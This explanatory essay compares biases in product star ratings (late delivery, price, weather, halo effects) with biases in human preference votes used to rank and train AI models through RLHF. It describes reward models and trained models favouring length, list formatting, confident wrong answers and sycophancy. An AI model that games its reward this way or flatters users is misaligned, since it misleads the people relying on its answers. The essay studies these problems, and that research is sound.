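# What product review bias teaches about human feedback for AI

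## What is measured when someone rates a product or an AI answer?

Online shops, booking sites and app stores ask customers to rate what they have bought, and show the average to later customers. AI developers similarly show people answers written by language models, the systems behind chatbots, and record which answers they like. They use the results to rank the models and help train them. In both cases the rating stands in for a target attribute that is harder to observe, such as how well a vacuum cleaner cleans or whether an answer is correct and useful. When something else affects the score, the result is an off-target rating.

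*The Big Short*, Michael Lewis's book on the financial crisis, came out in March 2010. One afternoon that month, 44 of its 81 reviews on Amazon gave it one star. *"The Big Short's" rough Amazon reception* (2010), published by Salon, reported that the reviewers were angry that there was no edition for the Kindle, Amazon's e-reader. One wrote, "This book gets 1 star from me because I can't even read it." Gruber (2010), a technology blogger, relayed a count of the one-star reviews, made when there were 64, in which fewer than half discussed the book at all. People who did review the book gave it high marks, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Big Short Gets Singed by Inflamed E-Book Passions* (2010), but its average still fell to about three stars.

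The AI example comes from Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous answers to the same request. One answer claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, and the other correctly explained the difference. The round pan covers about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117, but the voter chose the wrong answer. Surge AI, which published the case, says the voter chose it because it looked more confident, though a single vote is not enough to establish that. Its staff reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. Surge AI sells paid labelling to AI developers, so it has a commercial interest in finding volunteers careless. Similar evidence comes from a smaller check by researchers in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), which looked for factual claims in 50 rated conversations. It found 12 answers that made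 any, nine of which contained errors. In two cases the user had picked the option with the most mistakes.

### The forms of feedback

*Understanding Online Consumer Ratings and Reviews* (2019), from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), distinguishes ratings, which are marks on a scale such as one to five stars, from reviews, which are written text. Shops usually show the two together. Some shops run open systems, where anyone can post, and others run closed ones, which accept only confirmed buyers. A Kindle owner who refused to buy the printed *Big Short* could not have rated it in a closed system. A star rating is absolute, meaning that each customer scores one product on its own and decides for themselves what four stars mean.

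Chat applications often put thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer. The buttons are a two-level star rating, and users press them when they feel like it, in the middle of other work.

Paid annotators supply much of the feedback that trains the popular models. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes how a developer signs a contract with a data company, agrees with it on detailed written instructions, and receives the judgements in weekly batches. His example of a smaller contract runs for six weeks and costs about $500,000. The annotator reads a request and two answers, then casts a preference vote for the better one. Many interfaces also ask how much better it is, on a scale of five or eight steps, but developers usually discard that detail and keep only the winner. Meta used the strength of preference to train Llama 2, then dropped it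 for Llama 3 because the gains had shrunk. The vote records only which answer the annotator preferred, and both answers may be wrong.

Volunteers cast preference votes on public leaderboards. The largest began as a student project called Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. A visitor types a request, and the site picks two models to answer it. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) lists the four voting options: A is better, B is better, tie, or both are bad. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so their reputations cannot sway it. By mid-2026 the platform had gathered more than 82 million votes and drew over 10 million visitors a month, according to Arena's *$100M in eight months*. The French government runs a similar site, Compar:IA, and describes its ranking as a measure of preference, which differs from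 accuracy or technical ability.

Pairwise votes dominate, but people can teach a machine in many other ways. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 141 papers and found demonstrations, corrections, comments in ordinary language and facial expressions. It describes pairwise votes as a very limited form of feedback.

### From votes to a trained model

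Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, uses preference votes to change how a model behaves. Lambert describes the standard recipe, which OpenAI established with its InstructGPT model in 2022.

1. Developers start from a base model, which has learned only to continue text. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", one such model supplied George W. Bush and then ran on into the governor of Florida, internet gambling law and plant breeders' rights. Training on example questions and answers produces a model that replies and stops.
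2. This model writes several answers to each of many requests, and people compare them. InstructGPT's annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of four contains six pairs, and a ranking of nine contains 36.
3. Developers train a reward model on the results. It is usually a language model altered to put out a single number instead of text, and training adjusts it until the preferred answer in a pair tends to get the higher number.
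4. The language model answers fresh requests, the reward model scores the answers, and a learning algorithm shifts the language model towards answers that score highly. Because the reward model is only a stand-in for human judgement, developers also limit how far the language model may drift from where it started.

People judge answers only in the second step. In the fourth, the reward model's predictions replace their judgments. If annotators have favoured confident wrong answers, the model also gives higher scores to such answers when no annotator will see them.

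RLHF is now one part of a longer process. Developers also train models on tasks where a program can check the result, such as mathematics problems, and use AI judges for some comparisons. Lambert notes that the balance between human and AI judgements in the latest models is unknown.

### Turning choices into scores

A pile of votes says which answer won each comparison. To rank models or train a reward model, developers need a score for each item, and most get it from the Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952. The model gives every item a positive number, its strength. If A has strength *a* and B has strength *b*, then

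P(A beats B) = *a* / (*a* + *b*)

If three items have strengths 6, 3 and 1, the first beats the second with probability 6/9, or 67%. The second beats the third 75% of the time, and the first beats the third 86% of the time. In odds, these are 2 to 1, 3 to 1 and 6 to 1, and the last figure is the product of the other two. Because odds multiply this way, the formula can compare two items that were never judged against each other.

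In practice, developers use the logarithm of strength as the score, which here gives 1.79, 1.10 and 0. The chance of winning then depends only on the difference between two scores. Leaderboards rescale the scores to make them easier to read. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) applies a common convention to Compar:IA's data, in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning. On that scale, the first item leads the second by 120 points and the third by 311.

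A leaderboard estimates one score for each model. A reward model has to compute a score for each answer from its text, including answers it has never met, and it learns by paying a penalty on every vote:

penalty = −ln P(preferred answer beats rejected answer)

Suppose an annotator prefers the first of two items. If a reward model assigns them strengths of 6 and 3, the penalty is 0.41. If it assigns 3 and 6, the penalty is 1.10, and training raises the first item's strength relative to the second's, eventually reversing their order. The calculation does not include the annotator's reason for the preference.

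Giving each item one score is a simplification, and it predictably fails when the items are similar. Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, tested it on 1.8 million Arena votes. Votes between two versions of the same model were 1.37 times as decisive as their scores predicted, probably because near-copies differ in few details and voters decide on those. Correcting for this barely changed the order of the leaderboard. The error matters more to a laboratory that wants to measure how much better its new version is than the old one.

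### What a recorded rating contains

The errors that concern both fields fit into one line:

recorded rating = target quality + off-target part + social part + random noise

with the condition that a rating exists only for people who chose to give one.

The off-target part of a rating comes from things like the missing Kindle edition or whatever made the cake-pan answer attractive. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) measured one such effect in votes on AI systems that search the web and cite pages. The researchers checked whether each cited page supported the claim attached to it in a sample of about 800 conversations. In a Bradley–Terry analysis, answers with more supporting citations won more often (coefficient 0.29), but so did answers with more irrelevant citations (0.27). These are correlations, and they don't hold everywhere. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*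 (2026) found that human judges in two other datasets preferred answers with fewer citations. In one of those datasets, judges also marked down answers whose citations did not match the reference list. Some leaderboards try to subtract the effect of length and formatting afterwards, a method called style control.

The social part of a rating comes from other people's scores. A customer who sees a row of five-star ratings may give a higher score than they otherwise would, which researchers call herding.

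Random noise comes from slips, moods and choices between options that seem about equally good. When three experts re-judged 100 of the Search Arena votes, they agreed with the voter 68% of the time, excluding ties. Random guessing would give 50%. Not all of the disagreement is noise, since only the person who typed a request knows what they wanted from it.

Selection changes whose ratings enter the average rather than the ratings themselves. The OECD cites estimates that about 1% of consumers write the vast majority of reviews, and that people with very good or very bad experiences are more likely to write them, which helps produce the J-shaped distribution of stars. Selection also affects AI leaderboards. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that Arena's data reflect people's decisions to use the site and then to vote. Search Arena's released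 data contain 24,069 conversations and 12,652 votes, so nearly half of the conversations had no vote.

### Why more ratings do not cure the other errors

An example with invented numbers shows how differently these errors behave. Suppose a kettle deserves an average of 4.0 stars from everyone who bought it. Three parcels in ten arrive late, and each late delivery takes two stars off the buyer's rating, which lowers the average by 0.6. High early ratings raise later ones by 0.1. Buyers who leave ratings are somewhat keener than the rest, which adds 0.2. The average will settle at 3.7. Suppose individual ratings scatter around that figure with a standard deviation of 1.2 stars. If the ratings are independent, the random error of their average is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of ratings.

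| Number of ratings | Random error | Where the average falls 19 times in 20 | Lasting error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.24 | 3.23 to 4.17 | −0.3 |
| 400 | 0.06 | 3.58 to 3.82 | −0.3 |
| 10,000 | 0.012 | 3.68 to 3.72 | −0.3 |

With 25 ratings, the range is wide enough to include the true 4.0, but with 10,000 it is so narrow that it excludes it, so the extra ratings make a wrong figure look precise. The lasting error is smaller than late parcels alone would cause, because the other two errors push the average up. A shop that fixed only its deliveries would therefore see its average rise to 4.3, above the true 4.0.

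Preference votes behave the same way. If two models are equally good but one lays out its answers more attractively, and the layout adds 0.4 to its Bradley–Terry score, that model will win 60% of the votes. After 100 votes, the result is barely distinguishable from luck. After 10,000, the margin of error is about one percentage point, and the leaderboard shows a secure lead of 69 points even though the models are equally good.

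Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that RLHF assumes annotators understand the question alike, hold stable views and err at random. Pooling votes recovers the signal under those conditions. They accept that many comparisons between a clearly good and a clearly bad answer meet them, but judgements about harm or values often do not. In two feedback datasets, they found that annotators' inconsistency was systematic rather than random. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts and moved average ratings by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale.

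Their argument also applies to the first term of the equation. One annotator may take "helpful" to mean informative and another to mean emotionally supportive. Even if each annotator is consistent, their pooled votes don't measure a single quality.

Ratings alone cannot separate target quality from the lasting errors, so they have to be checked against a criterion, which is an independent measure. The best-known attempt for products is a 2016 study by de Langhe, Fernbach and Lichtenstein, summarised by the OECD. It compared 344,157 Amazon ratings of 1,272 products with test scores from the magazine *Consumer Reports*. The two agreed poorly, and the Amazon ratings did not predict the products' second-hand prices. Other scholars disputed the conclusions, and the OECD adds that the magazine's laboratory tests use equipment that ordinary customers don't have. For AI answers, a criterion might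 be a fact-check or a program that runs the code. Many requests have no such check, which is why Miroyan and colleagues do not treat the preferred answer as the correct one.

### How the settings differ

| | Shop star ratings | Thumbs up or down | Paid preference votes | Public leaderboards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who rates | Volunteers, sometimes only confirmed buyers | Volunteers among users | Paid annotators with instructions | Volunteers |
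| Scale | Absolute | Absolute | Comparison | Comparison |
| Others' ratings | Usually visible | Hidden | Usually hidden | Model names and votes hidden until the vote |
| Model trained on the result | No | Sometimes | Yes, as a rule | Possible, as developers receive some data |

Asking people to choose between two answers avoids one problem with star ratings, which is that some raters are harsher than others. A harsh rater is equally harsh on both answers, so the harshness doesn't affect the choice. A feature the rating isn't meant to measure can still affect it, unless both answers have that feature equally. Hiding other people's verdicts removes most of their influence on the rater. Assigning items to paid annotators removes the bias that arises when people rate only what they feel strongly about, but those annotators may not judge as the eventual users would.

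The last row of the table has no close parallel in shops. Arena's *FAQ* says that the site shares conversations with companies working to improve their models, and companies collect paid votes largely to train models. A misleading star average leads some customers to buy the wrong kettle, but it doesn't change the kettle. When a reward model learns the same kind of error, training changes the AI's answers to fit that error.

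## Why do shoppers mark a product down for things that are not the product?

Many of the people who gave *The Big Short* one star said why. Most off-target ratings come without an explanation, so researchers have to infer the cause by comparing scores that customers gave under different conditions. They have found that customers mark products down over delivery dates, prices and bad weather, and use a question about one thing to complain about another. Some customers do this knowingly and others don't, which affects what a shop can do about it.

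### Delivery

Shoppers tend to rate a product lower when it arrives late or early, even though the delivery date doesn't change the product. *Please Arrive On Time* (Nozari and Alavi, 2026) measured this effect using more than 11 million purchases by 500,000 customers of a large e-commerce platform. Late delivery lowered ratings by 0.4 stars on average, and by up to 0.6 in some product categories. Early delivery lowered them by 0.2 on average, and by up to 0.5.

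Simply comparing late parcels with punctual ones would not establish this. Bulky furniture, for instance, might travel slowly and also disappoint its buyers more often, so late parcels would score worse even if nobody minded waiting. Researchers often deal with this by matching each late purchase to a punctual one that is otherwise similar, but the groups here were too unbalanced for matching to work well. Nozari and Alavi used a machine-learning method called the R-learner. One model predicts the rating from what is known about the purchase, leaving out when it arrived. Another predicts how likely such a purchase is to arrive late. The method then looks for the effect that best links the errors of the two predictions:

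rating − expected rating ≈ effect × (late − probability of being late)

Here "late" is 1 for a late parcel and 0 for a punctual one. Suppose one kind of purchase averages 4.2 stars and arrives late 20% of the time. If lateness lowers a rating by 0.4 stars, the late purchases should average 3.88, or 0.8 × 0.4 below the expected 4.2, and the punctual ones 4.28, or 0.2 × 0.4 above it. The calculation corrects only for things the platform has recorded. If careless sellers both post late and pack badly, and nothing in the records identifies them, some of the harm from bad packing will look like an effect of lateness.

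Customers were also more likely to leave a rating when a parcel came early or late. A late delivery can therefore lower the average by making people who would have rated anyway give lower scores, or by prompting ratings from annoyed customers who otherwise wouldn't have left one.

The measured penalty for late delivery is 0.4 stars, a fifth of what the earlier kettle example assumed. If three parcels in ten arrive late, the product's average falls by 0.12. That is still enough to mislead a shopper choosing between kettles rated 4.3 and 4.4, because the gap may come from the couriers rather than the kettles.

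Early delivery lowers product ratings, which the researchers had not expected, according to Tippie College of Business (2026), the school where both work. If customers were just passing on their feelings about the service, an early parcel would raise the score, because it is better service than the platform promised. The researchers suggest that customers use the wait to persuade themselves that the purchase was sensible, and that an early parcel arrives while they still have doubts. Psychologists call the discomfort of such doubts cognitive dissonance.

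Food and drink were the exception, with experienced customers rating them slightly higher when they came early. Nozari and Alavi attribute this to reordering, because someone buying the same coffee for the fifth time has no doubts to settle. The result fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, since purchase records cannot show what customers were thinking while they waited. An early parcel can also be a nuisance to someone who had arranged to be at home the next day, and people may be happier to get coffee early than to get a bookcase early.

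Expectations also affect ratings of the delivery itself. Tmall, a Chinese shopping platform owned by Alibaba, asks buyers to rate delivery separately. *Logistics Performance, Ratings, and Its Impact on Customer Purchasing Behavior and Sales*, an analysis of more than 15 million Tmall orders, found that buyers gave lower delivery ratings when a parcel took longer than two days, even if nobody had promised them a date. They seem to have set their own deadline. Buyers who had paid for or requested priority service gave lower delivery ratings when the parcel arrived after the date they expected. A three-day delivery could therefore satisfy one customer and annoy another, depending on what each expected.

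### Price

Price helps set a customer's expectations. Li and Hitt (2010), in *Price Effects in Online Product Reviews*, distinguish a product's perceived quality from its perceived value, which is the difference between quality and price. A site that asks for one score leaves customers to decide whether to report quality or value. Li and Hitt compared digital camera ratings from several differently designed review systems with the cameras' market prices. The single scores correlated more closely with ratings of value than with ratings of quality.

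Whether this is an error depends on who reads the rating. If every buyer paid the same price, a score for value would be a reasonable guide to whether the camera is worth buying. But camera prices change often, and new shoppers rarely know what earlier buyers paid. Suppose a camera deserves 4.5 stars for quality, but buyers take off half a star because it costs $500. The shop then cuts the price to $350. A shopper who takes the 4.0 stars as a measure of quality will underrate the camera, because the score still reflects the old price. If the price had gone up instead, the old reviews would overstate the camera's value. Li and Hitt recommend that sites ask about quality and value separately.

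Readers could correct for price if they knew how much it had affected the ratings. *A Rater-Reader Inconsistency* (Ying Zeng, Thomas Hsee and Christopher Hsee, *Psychology & Marketing*, November 2025; title as listed in Hsee, 2025) tested whether readers make this correction. According to University of Colorado Boulder's *You're probably misreading online reviews. Here's why*, its six studies used everyday items such as power banks, home projectors and maps. Some participants rated products they had used, and others, acting as prospective buyers, judged the products from those ratings.

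The raters were harsher on expensive products, and the readers didn't allow for this. Unless they deliberately considered how price had shaped the ratings, readers underestimated the quality of the expensive items and sometimes thought the cheaper product was better. Zeng, who studies this bias, admits that she still falls for cheap products with high scores. She advises giving an expensive product with a slightly low rating the benefit of the doubt, especially when it is on sale.

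Researchers disagree about why price has this effect. Zeng describes a rating as a ratio of quality to price, and mentions the pain of paying. On this account, getting a bargain should in itself lead a customer to give a higher score. Alternatively, a high price may lead customers to expect something good, and they then mark down a product that turns out to be ordinary. The two explanations make different predictions about products that customers already know well. At a familiar hotel, a bargain should still raise the score under the first explanation, but price should matter less under the second because guests already know how good the hotel is.

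*Why Do Product Prices Affect Review Ratings?* used reviews from a Japanese hotel-booking site to separate the possible explanations. Price affected ratings more when guests were less certain about a hotel's quality, as the expectations account predicts. Getting a better deal was not, by itself, a main reason for a higher rating. There was also suggestive evidence that guests who received good service were more forgiving of high prices. The study covers only one market, and people may judge a hotel stay differently from a power bank, so it does not rule out that the pain of paying affects ratings elsewhere. Whichever explanation is right, a lower price can improve the score without improving the product, and *Harvesting Ratings* considers sellers who might set prices with this in mind.

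If customers judge a product against what they expected of it, the same star rating can mean different things for different products. *Consumers Believe Star Ratings are Comparable Even When They are Not* (Meister and Reinholtz, 2022) makes this argument about ratings in general. A budget hotel and a luxury hotel may both have 4.5 stars because each did about as well as its guests expected.

### Weather and mood

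Weather is close to a natural experiment, because customers cannot choose it and rain at home after a trip cannot have made the hotel worse. In *Offline Context Affects Online Reviews*, Brandes and Dover (2022) combined 12 years of hotel bookings and reviews with weather records for the guests' homes and the hotels. The data covered 3 million bookings and 340,000 reviews, according to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, where Dover works. The researchers linked each review to a booking, so they could separate the weather on the day of writing from the weather during the stay.

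People wrote 6.5% more hotel reviews on rainy days, and the ratings in those reviews were 0.1 points lower. That drop equals 59% of the gap between the average ratings of four-star and five-star hotels in the data, which implies a gap of only about 0.17 points. The effect did not depend on the weather during the guests' stays.

Brandes and Dover think rain lowers scores by putting people in a worse mood, and also keeps them indoors with time to write. Among almost 300,000 review texts, those written on rainy days were less positive but longer and more detailed, which supports this. They also suggest that a gloomy day may bring bad memories of the trip to mind. In that case, the complaints might be accurate, and guests writing in sunshine would be leaving something out.

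This kind of error distorts comparisons less than its size suggests. Guests of good and bad hotels both get rain, so over many reviews it lowers every hotel's average by roughly the same amount and the ranking stays the same. Rain would distort the ranking only if some hotels drew more of their guests from wet places. Late delivery or a high price is different because it can repeatedly affect one product's ratings without affecting its rivals' ratings.

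Weather can also affect a rating by changing how well the product seems to work. *Quality in Context* (Meister and Reinholtz, 2025) analysed 218,918 ratings from REI, an American outdoor equipment retailer. After controlling for climate and season, it found that cold-weather gear got lower ratings in cold weather than in warm weather. Rain jackets similarly got lower ratings when it rained. Customers who were cold blamed the coat and didn't allow enough for the temperature.

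A bad mood is unlikely to explain this result. If cold weather had made people grumpy, it should have lowered their ratings of everything, but temperature had no effect on ratings of bicycles, tents or skis. This doesn't contradict the hotel study, which was about rain. The result shows that customers can judge other products fairly and still misjudge the one that the weather puts under strain. The error may also persist. A coat that people mostly wear in severe cold faces a harder test than one they wear to the shops, so it could get a lower average rating even if it is warmer.

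The effect seemed to be smaller when reviewers explicitly considered the conditions or could more easily recall information about them. A review form could therefore ask where and in what weather the customer wore the coat before asking for a star rating. Meister and Reinholtz also reproduced the effect in a laboratory experiment, so an unnoticed difference between cold-day and warm-day shoppers is less likely to explain it.

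### Answering a question that nobody asked

The hotel guests and coat buyers were probably trying to give fair ratings, but some people deliberately use a rating to complain about something else. For example, a diner who enjoyed a restaurant's food but is furious about the service gets a survey that asks only about the food, and gives the food a low score to get the complaint across. David Gal and Derek Rucker, marketing researchers at Northwestern University's Kellogg School, called this "response substitution" in 2011. Kellogg Insight's *Answering Unasked Questions* (2012) describes the three experiments they used to test it.

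In one experiment, volunteers read about two women who each spent $250 treating friends to fondue. Jane took her friends to a restaurant. Anne bought a fondue set, entertained at home and never used the set again. The volunteers considered only Anne wasteful. They rated her intelligence lower when they were asked about it first than when they were asked about wastefulness first. Gal and Rucker conclude that people who had not yet been able to criticise Anne's wastefulness expressed that criticism in their rating of her intelligence.

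This result may also arise because survey respondents tend to leave out of an answer what they have already said. Someone who has just called Anne wasteful may understand the next question as "apart from that, how intelligent is she?" The order of the questions would then affect the answers even if nobody wanted to vent.

The snack-bar experiment is harder to explain this way. Volunteers looked at pictures of a snack bar and rated its quality. The survey described the manufacturer as either clearly moral or immoral, and asked how much a company's morals mattered to them when they shopped. It also told some of them that they could add any comments they liked at the end. Among those who were not expecting a comment box, the company's morals affected ratings of the bar's quality, especially for people who cared more about morals. The promise of a comment box reduced the effect. The volunteers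 had not written any comments when they rated the bar, so they could not have been avoiding repetition. The promise also would not have changed anyone's sincere belief that an immoral company makes worse food.

The remaining experiment showed that people substitute praise as well as blame. Volunteers imagined getting excellent food and service at a newly renovated restaurant, then rated its décor and lighting. Some thought their answer would probably convey how they felt about the restaurant as a whole. These people rated the décor higher when they did not know they would be able to comment than when they did.

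Rucker's "simple remedy," quoted in Mays (2010, *Companies*), is to tell people at the start that they will have room for other thoughts. A comment box that they discover only on the last page comes too late to affect their scores.

These were small imaginary situations, and none of the volunteers had eaten the snack bar or paid for the dinner. Political surveys provide evidence about opinions that people really hold. *Asking About Attitude Change* (Graham and Coppock, 2021) discusses a 2017 Alabama poll, taken after several women accused the Senate candidate Roy Moore of sexual misconduct toward them when they were minors. The poll asked 575 voters whether the allegations made them more or less likely to support Moore, and 29% chose "more likely". Graham and Coppock think these voters meant that they supported him anyway, not that the allegations had won him their votes. In their own experiments,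 people who were randomly assigned to state their opinion before being asked how it had changed reported substantially less change.

It is less clear that a comment box would work in a shop. The *Big Short* reviewers had one and still gave the book one star. A private survey reaches only the company, so a comment conveys a complaint as well as a score does. On Amazon, a low rating also lowers an average that everyone can see, so an angry customer has a reason to leave one even after explaining the problem.

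### The halo effect

After a bad experience, customers can unintentionally lower the score for something unrelated. In the halo effect, a general impression of a person or product affects how people judge each of its qualities. The psychologist Edward Thorndike named the effect in 1920, after finding that army officers' ratings of their men's physique, intelligence and character matched more closely than seemed believable. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson showed in 1977 how little people notice it. Students watched one of two interviews with the same teacher, who had a foreign accent and behaved warmly in one interview and coldly in the other. Those who saw the warm version found his appearance, mannerisms and accent more appealing, but generally denied that liking him had affected these judgements.

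Two diners at the restaurant with the terrible service could both give the food two stars for different reasons, and the restaurant couldn't tell the difference from its records. One thinks the food deserved four stars but marks it down to protest the service. The other remembers the food as poor because the service was bad, which is a negative halo effect.

Yair and Huber (2021), in *How Robust Is Evidence of Partisan Perceptual Bias in Survey Responses?*, tried to separate halo effects from substitution in politics. Americans' ratings of how attractive a potential date looks depend partly on which party the person supports. Either party loyalty changes how people see a face, or they know the person is good-looking and give a lower rating to express disapproval. Graham and Coppock report that the gap shrank substantially when people could also rate the person's moral values, so a good part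 of it was expression. The rest may be a halo effect, or it may come from people who still wanted to express disapproval after one extra question. An experiment like this can show that substitution accounts for at least a certain share of an error, but not that the rest is halo.

The two errors need different remedies. The protesting diner already has an accurate opinion of the food, and the restaurant can get it by offering somewhere else to complain about the service. The other diner believes the food deserves two stars, and will still give it two stars after complaining about the waiter in a comment box. To prevent this halo effect, the restaurant has to keep general impressions from influencing the judgement of the food, for example by serving the same dish to people who have not met the waiter. Similarly, a company worried that its reputation affects its ratings can hide the brand name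 from the people who test its products. If it can't do that, it can check the ratings against a criterion.

A possible middle course is to ask people to correct for the influence themselves. This seems to have helped the coat buyers, who could easily see that the cold day was part of the problem. Graham and Coppock tested a more demanding version, in which people say what they think now and then what they would have thought without a certain piece of information. A shop could similarly ask how many stars a customer would have given if the parcel had come on time. In the political experiments, this method was more accurate than asking people directly how their views had changed, though they sometimes guessed wrong. It is likely to work less well for halo effects, because people who don't believe an impression has influenced them will see nothing to correct for.

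One of the two errors may also turn into the other over time. Gal suggests that people who like a restaurant's food but say they don't might talk themselves into believing it. A protest that begins as substitution would then become a sincere opinion, and people given a comment box a month later would no longer report their original opinion.

Nobody can tell from star ratings alone which error causes the penalty for late delivery. Customers may be annoyed with the courier and have nowhere else to say so, or their annoyance may make the product seem worse. A shop could find out by taking a random half of the customers whose parcels arrived late and telling them, before they rate the product, that it will ask about delivery separately. If their product ratings returned to normal, the other half had been using theirs to complain about the courier. Nozari and Alavi suggest gift cards or discounts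 for late deliveries, which could reduce the annoyance in either case. But a customer pleased with a gift card may also add stars for it.

The same test applies to preference votes. Arena already uses one remedy for the halo effect by hiding the models' names until after the vote, but it cannot hide an answer's tone, which is part of the answer. If the voter in the cake-pan case knew the confident answer was wrong and chose it for its style, a separate rating for style might have changed the vote. If the confidence made the wrong answer seem right, only checking the arithmetic would have helped.

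## Which irrelevant features raise the ratings of AI answers?

The voter who preferred the wrong cake-pan answer may have responded to its confident tone, layout, length or something else. Researchers have concentrated on six such features: length, formatting, technical wording, vagueness, confident tone and sycophancy (agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy or good advice).

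When a reward model gives high scores to an irrelevant feature, the error can have three sources. People may really like the feature. Among the answers they compared, the feature may have happened to appear more often in those they preferred for other reasons. Or the votes may favor the feature only slightly, and the reward model amplifies that tendency. The source matters because better instructions for annotators won't stop a reward model from amplifying a slight tendency.

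### Isolating one feature

Comparing long answers with short ones doesn't show the effect of length, because longer answers usually contain more information too. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, dealt with this by making pairs of answers that differ mainly in one feature:

1. A language model answers a request.
2. It rewrites the answer to add the feature, for example by making it longer while changing nothing else.
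3. It rewrites the new version to take the feature out again.

The researchers compared the answers from steps 2 and 3. Rewriting also makes small accidental changes to the text, and comparing two rewritten versions should cancel most of them out.

The researchers made 100 pairs for each of five features. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid online raters judged the pairs for four of the features, and the researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves because the requests concerned technical research. Four reward models, all trained on the same preference data, scored the same pairs.

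| Feature added | How often people chose the answer with it | How often reward models did |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 33.7% | 60.1% |
| List formatting | About as often as the reward models | 89.5% |
| Technical wording | 20.9% | 47.5% |
| Vagueness | Much less often than the reward models | About 61% |
| Sycophancy | About 50% | Less often than people |

Across the five features, the reward models contradicted the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, partly because that majority was often narrow. Bharadwaj and colleagues' published agreement rates imply that, among pairs with a winner, all three raters chose the winner in only about 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs, compared with 57% of the vagueness pairs.

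This method can only test features that somebody has thought of. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's in My Human Feedback?*, worked in the other direction, starting from seven existing datasets and looking for whatever distinguished the answers people chose. They turned each answer into a list of numbers representing its meaning and subtracted one list from the other. A small neural network called a sparse autoencoder then described each difference using, on average, four features out of a possible 32. A language model looked at examples of each feature and gave it a name, such as "uses emojis". Finally, the researchers estimated each feature's effect on the vote:

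P(A wins) = σ(α + βz + γℓ)

Here *z* measures how much more answer A shows the feature than answer B, and ℓ is the difference in word count. The function σ turns any number into a probability, and α is a constant. A positive β means people tended to choose answers that showed more of the feature, even when the lengths were equal.

Movva and colleagues distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from the ones its raters express. If both answers in every pair are equally polite, the votes can't show how much raters care about politeness. The estimated effects are correlations. The researchers also left out questions with objectively correct answers, so their results don't show how often raters choose formatting over accuracy.

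### Length

RLHF tends to make models wordier. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of RLHF's apparent benefit was just extra length. They trained a small language model on three sets of comparisons. One set, WebGPT, contained human votes on answers to open questions, and training on it raised the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens (words or pieces of words).

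The researchers then grouped the answers by length and measured how much the reward had risen within each group. On WebGPT, these within-group increases accounted for only 2% of the total gain, and the rest came from the shift to longer answers. They accounted for 53% of the gain in a dataset built from upvotes on technical questions and 27% in one with machine-generated preferences.

In another experiment, they replaced the reward model with a formula that rewarded answers only for being close to a target length. On WebGPT, the resulting model beat the starting model in 56% of comparisons, almost matching the 58% for ordinary RLHF. The judges were AI systems imitating human annotators, and they may have favoured length themselves. But the longest of eight answers from the starting model won only 48% of the time, so training for length must have changed something else that the judges favoured.

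The reward model seems to have exaggerated the preference for length. Voters only slightly preferred longer answers, but the reward model's scores on WebGPT had a correlation of 0.72 with length, where 1 would be a perfect match. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the data so that the chosen answers were not longer overall, the correlation vanished, but the share of votes the reward model predicted correctly fell from 61.5% to 52.6%. Guessing would get 50%, so most of what this reward model had learned about people's preferences depended on length.

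Since then, developers have tried to remove the preference for length, and some have gone too far. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models, four near the top of a public benchmark and one older. For school mathematics problems, it paired a wrong answer of about 184 words with a correct one of either 171 or 477 words. A good reward model should pick the correct answer equally often at either length. The older model picked the correct answer much more often when it was long, while several of the newer models picked it less often. A 2023 warning that reward models favour long answers can therefore be wrong about a current model.

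People in the rewriting experiment chose the longer answer only a third of the time, but this doesn't mean they dislike long answers in general. The rewriting added words but not much information. In the published example, a sentence saying that exercise "reduces stress" became one about "notable reductions in cortisol levels associated with stress".

### Formatting

List formatting is the only feature in the table that people clearly like. They chose the structured answer about as often as the reward models did, so the reward models reproduced a human preference here. Bharadwaj and colleagues also examined 2,500 of the human choices used to train the reward models. When only one of the two answers was formatted as a list, annotators picked it 65.5% of the time.

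Movva and colleagues found the same preference in votes from Arena. At equal length, headings, lists and bold type raised an answer's chance of winning by 19 percentage points. Style control subtracts this kind of effect. In Community Alignment, a dataset collected to study differences in people's values, writing in paragraphs instead of bullet points lowered an answer's chance of winning by 48 points.

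Despite that average, an estimated 18% of Community Alignment's annotators preferred paragraphs, and annotators differed more over this feature than over any other the researchers examined. A reward model that learns one set of preferences for everyone will train the language model to give lists even to people who prefer paragraphs.

### Technical wording and vagueness

A lopsided sample can mislead a reward model, as happened with technical wording. In one rewritten pair, the plain answer said that exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure, while the technical one said that physical activity "facilitates hemodynamic homeostasis". People chose the technical version in about a fifth of such pairs, but the reward models showed almost no preference.

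In the training data, however, answers with technical terms had won 54.4% of the time against answers without them. This is probably because technical terms often come with expert knowledge in ordinary answers. Someone may choose the more knowledgeable answer despite its wording, but the vote counts in favour of both the knowledge and the wording. Another possible explanation, from Bharadwaj and colleagues, is that raters notice a feature more when it is the only difference between two answers.

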